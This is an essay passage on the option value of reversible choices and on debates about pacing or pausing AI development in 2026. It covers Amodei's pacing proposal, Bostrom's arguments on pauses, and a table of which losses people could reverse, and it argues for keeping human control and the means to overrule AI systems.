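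Suppose a country is considering replacing its human teachers with AI ones. Human teachers provide 6 units of value a year, and the AI teachers are equally likely to provide 10 or 2. If the change is permanent, its expected value is also 6, so the country has no reason to prefer either. If the country can quickly test the AI teachers and go back to human ones when the results are bad, it will end up with either 10 or 6, for an average of 8. Economists call the extra 2 units a year the "option value" of being able to go back. The country should be willing to spend up to that much to keep training some human teachers so that it can.

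The option is worth this much only if people can recognise a bad result. If the AI teachers left pupils unable to judge their own education, people might never ask for the human teachers back.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests several ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy, making some commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. For example, a law could let AI systems run courts for ten years and then expire unless voters renewed it. But the expiry date would do little to keep options open if by then no human judges were left and voters depended on the same AI systems to tell them how the courts had performed.

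Keeping options open also has drawbacks. A society that reflected for ever on what future it wanted would never build one. Someone would also have to stop impatient people from acting first. If that takes a government powerful enough to control all AI development, the government itself could become impossible to change.

### Pacing AI in 2026

By 2026, the philosophical argument about speed was shaping company policy. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without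 waiting for others. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, agreed and promised that OpenAI would match it.

Amodei had stressed speed more in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described many ways AI could go wrong. Häggström criticised him for insisting that companies had to keep making AI more capable, and for ending the essay with the words "We have no time to lose".

Some people in power did not accept the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. CBS News reported that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

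In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI rather than a slower pace, because they thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

The strongest moral argument against any of these delays is that more people would die. If a superintelligence would quickly end most deaths from disease and ageing, a one-year delay could mean close to 62 million more deaths. But in a world of 8 billion, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.8 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die because of it. This comparison counts lives rather than years of life, and leaves out everyone who might be born later.

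The 62 million figure is also close to the maximum possible loss. Bostrom points out that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He is discussing AI systems just short of superintelligence, but even the best drug would take time to reach a village without a clinic.

The online essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing or medicine because it could cause human extinction. It traces that idea to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that protecting humanity's long-term future matters more than reaching it quickly. Someone who rejects Bostrom's argument can still oppose a reckless launch for the sake of people alive today, but would have less reason to accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

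A pause could also make things worse, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. For example, development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Enforcing the pause could also require so much surveillance and control that governments became more totalitarian, harming the freedom that many supporters of a pause hope to protect.

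He thinks these problems are less likely if the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra care, since its pause ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is currently only a few months. Such a short lead helps explain why Amodei's plan needs more than one company. Anthropic can let evaluators in on its own, but if it slows down alone, a less cautious rival may soon overtake it.

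A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but puts it off each time she reaches the edge. Officials could likewise keep postponing the launch, especially if they were always healthy enough to expect to live many more years. A fixed end date would reduce this danger but could force a launch before the AI was safe. An agreement could instead specify in advance which tests the AI must pass, though Bostrom warns that precise and sensible standards would be hard to write.

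### Which losses people could reverse

Whether to risk a loss depends partly on whether people could recover from it. The possible losses differ greatly in this respect.

| Loss | Whether people could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Paid work and the routine it provides | Mostly, if they still have the skills to organise it |
| A practical skill | Yes, if somebody can still teach it |
| A language, a wild species or an old theatre | Rarely, since a replacement would have a different history |
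| Values and desires that technology has changed | Only if they still have a reason to want the old ones back |
| Human control over important systems | Only while they can overrule or replace those systems |
| Lives lost during a delay | No |
| Humanity itself | No |

Being needed is harder to recover than the table's first row suggests. People in a solved world could easily bring back jobs, but the work would be necessary only if they also gave up some of the machines that met their needs. A ban on such machines, like the one in Bernard Suits's Utopia, could lead to deaths. It would be safer to adopt the machines while keeping as many human ties and demanding activities as possible, and this does not require stopping AI development.

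Human control needs protection earlier, because people need it to reverse other changes. If a new way of life made them miserable, they could change it as long as they still ran their institutions, but they could be stuck with it if they had lost control. This is a reason to require working ways to overrule an AI system before giving it power, even if the system seems safe and the requirement delays its benefits.

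Particular valuable things, such as a language, need a different kind of protection. A government would do better to support the people who still speak a language than to wait until it dies and pay others to learn it from recordings. Teaching it from recordings might save something worth having, but it couldn't undo the language's death. Supporting the remaining speakers, too, is compatible with building AI quickly.

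Irreversibility can also be a reason against waiting, because death is irreversible. If advanced AI is launched ten years late, humanity can still enjoy nearly all of its future, but a woman with cystic fibrosis who dies in the ninth year will not live to benefit. A government that asks her to wait should be able to tell her what researchers expect to learn in that time and how it will decide that they have learned enough.
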